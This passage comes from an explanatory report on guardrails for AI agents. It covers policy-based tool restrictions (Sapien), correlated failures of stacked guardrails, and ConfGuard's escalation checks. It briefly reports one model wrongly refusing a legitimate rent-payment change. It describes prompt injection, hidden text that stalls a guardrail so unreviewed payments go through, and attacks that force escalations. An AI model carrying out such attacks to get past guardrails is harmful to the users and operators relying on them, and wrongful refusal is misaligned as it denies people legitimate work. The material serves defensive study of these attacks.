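To test Sapien, the researchers assumed that an attacker fully controlled the agent, then checked whether the policy permitted any sequence of tool calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. With policies from four models, Sapien ruled out 93% to 95% of attacks on AgentDojo, compared with 83% to 87% for a simple list of permitted tools. On Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer tasks where many attacks misuse tools that the task needs, Sapien ruled out 62% to 85% of attacks, compared with 22% to 35%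 for the list.

This protection is less certain than that of an audited hard-deny list, because it depends on a model translating the request correctly. Loosely written policies accounted for 16% of the attacks that remained possible on Toolathlon. Also, if a user asks the agent to follow the instructions on a web page, Sapien writes part of the policy from that page, so anyone who can edit the page can influence the policy.

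With Sapien, agents completed one to five fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks than without a policy. The average time per task rose from 12 to 62 seconds, depending on the model, to between 66 and 144 seconds, mostly because writing the policy takes time. When Sapien refuses a call, it also gives the agent the reason. On Toolathlon, these explanations helped the agent get past 84% of refusals within one retry, but an attacker who controlled the agent would receive them too.

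### Two guardrails that must both allow

In ARM, an action needs the approval of every layer. The same principle can combine two learned guardrails, with different effects on the two kinds of error. Suppose that each guardrail has a fail-open rate of 10% and a fail-closed rate of 5%, and that an action goes ahead only if both allow it. If their errors are independent, the combined rates are

$$
\mathrm{FO} = 0.10 \times 0.10 = 1\%
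\qquad
\mathrm{FC} = 1 - 0.95 \times 0.95 = 9.75\%
$$

The second guardrail removes nine-tenths of the fail-open errors but nearly doubles the fail-closed ones. If the two guardrails always make the same mistakes, the operator pays for the second one, but the fail-open rate stays at 10% and the fail-closed rate at 5%.

Real pairs usually fall somewhere in between. If *p* is the fail-open rate of each guardrail and *r* is the correlation between their errors, both miss the same prohibited request with probability

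$$
P(\text{both miss}) = p^2 + r\,p(1-p)
$$

With *p* at 10%, a modest correlation of 0.3 raises the combined fail-open rate from 1% to 3.7%.

Guardrails' errors can be correlated even if different teams build them separately. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) cites a result by Eckhardt and Lee that differences in difficulty between cases are enough to make independently developed programs fail together. Suppose two guardrails both catch the most obvious 80% of prohibited requests, and each misses half of the other 20%. Each then has a fail-open rate of 10%. Even if their errors on the difficult requests are independent, both miss a quarter of those requests. That is 5% of all prohibited requests, compared with 1% if their errors were independent across all of them. The same paper cites evidence that models from different vendors agree on most of the cases that both get wrong.

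An attacker can make both guardrails more likely to fail together by looking for a weakness they share. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) cites work showing that an attacker who finds such a weakness can defeat a whole set of classifiers with the effort needed to defeat one. Estimates that multiply failure rates therefore need care. In an example from *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), stacking safeguards reduces the chance of failure from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 billion, but only if the safeguards fail independently.

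Combining a learned guardrail with a hard-deny list gives more predictable results. If the three assumptions hold, the combination never allows a request on the list, however the guardrail's errors are distributed. For all other requests, the combination fails open as often as the guardrail does alone.

### Attacks that aim at refusal or delay

A system in which any component can refuse gives an attacker more ways to stop legitimate work. To measure the effect on an agent's tasks, Zhou and colleagues gave a web agent ten shopping tasks on a site with hidden text that slowed its guardrail by making it reason at great length. In two of the four conditions, they stopped the guardrail after 30 seconds and applied a default.

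| Condition | Tasks completed | Average guardrail time per step | Guardrail timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 5 of 10 | 1.3 seconds | 0 |
| Attack, no 30-second limit | 4 of 10 | 35.3 seconds | 5 |
| Attack, allow after 30 seconds | 6 of 10 | 22.3 seconds | 17 |
| Attack, refuse after 30 seconds | 3 of 10 | 57.5 seconds | 34 |

The test covered only ten tasks, so the differences in how many were completed mean little, but the effects of the timeouts are clear. When the guardrail timed out and the default was to allow, the agent entered payment details and placed an order with ten of its 11 steps unreviewed, while a default of refusing led the system to block 34 of the agent's 55 actions. More capable guardrail models did not solve the problem, because they followed the planted structure more faithfully and reasoned for even longer.

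The delay can also spread to other agents. In a test where several agents shared a guardrail, text planted in one agent's material kept the guardrail busy for more than 12 minutes. The other agents waited about two minutes each, and the system got 23% less done.

Fixed checks such as ARM's are much harder to slow down in this way because they generate no text. An operator could also set a different default for each type of action, so that if the guardrail times out, the agent can keep reading but can't pay for anything. An attacker could still block payments, but could not get one through without review.

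Sending uncertain cases to a person also has a drawback. *ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) protects an agent that schedules maintenance for machines such as jet engines. One check compares the estimate of an engine's remaining life with its recent history, since the true value can't rise and can fall by at most one cycle per cycle of use. If the estimate breaks this pattern by more than a set margin, the case goes to a person. The researchers therefore treat forced escalation as a second goal for attackers, who may settle for stopping the agent from doing useful work if they can't change its decisions.

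They put the cost of each escalation at $45, for half an hour of a maintenance planner's time. On undisturbed data, the check escalated 2.7% of cases, within its target of 5%. At 1,000 decisions a day, that would cost about $1,200 a day. An attacker who could trigger the check every time would raise the cost to $45,000 a day and create more escalations than any planner could handle.

ConfGuard also has a fixed rule that derives the right level of urgency from the estimate and rejects the agent's decision if it doesn't match that level. When every rejection went straight to a person, the system escalated 46% of ordinary decisions, mainly because the language model often deviated from the rule even when there was no attack. Giving the model one chance to correct itself reduced that share to 8%.

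### Where no rule can state what is harmful

ConfGuard shows that a fixed rule can make a learned component's decision worse when the rule relies on false data. When an attacker altered the sensor readings, the resulting estimate wrongly indicated that immediate maintenance was needed. In 102 of 300 such cases, the language model chose a cautious and harmless alternative, an inspection. The fixed rule rejected that answer because it did not match the false estimate, and the model then switched to immediate maintenance. With this rule as the only check, the attack succeeded 88% of the time, compared with 54% when nothing overruled the model. Adding the check on the engine's history reduced the rate to 12%.

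Many decisions also depend on meaning, which no rule can express. A plain rule was enough for GuardBench, but no field records whether an email summarizes a document faithfully, or whether a chatbot's reply would help somebody build a weapon. Of the attacks that Sapien's policies failed to rule out, 82% on AgentDojo and 84% on Toolathlon depended on meaning in this way. Most worked through text that the agent wrote, such as a message or the contents of a file.

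Sapien leaves part of this judgement to a language model, but limits what a wrong answer can do. If the user asks the agent to summarize a file and email the summary to Alice, fixed code ensures that the agent reads that file and sends one email, to Alice's address. The model then judges only whether the email is a faithful summary. An attacker who fools the model can get a false summary sent to Alice, but cannot change the recipient or add a second email.

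The model can still refuse wrongly. In one test, it blocked a legitimate change to a user's rent payment because the request mentioned a "standing order" but the bank's records listed a one-time payment.

Fixed code can enforce much less in a guardrail that screens chat messages. It can limit a message's length or how often a user may try, but the learned model still determines whether the content is allowed.
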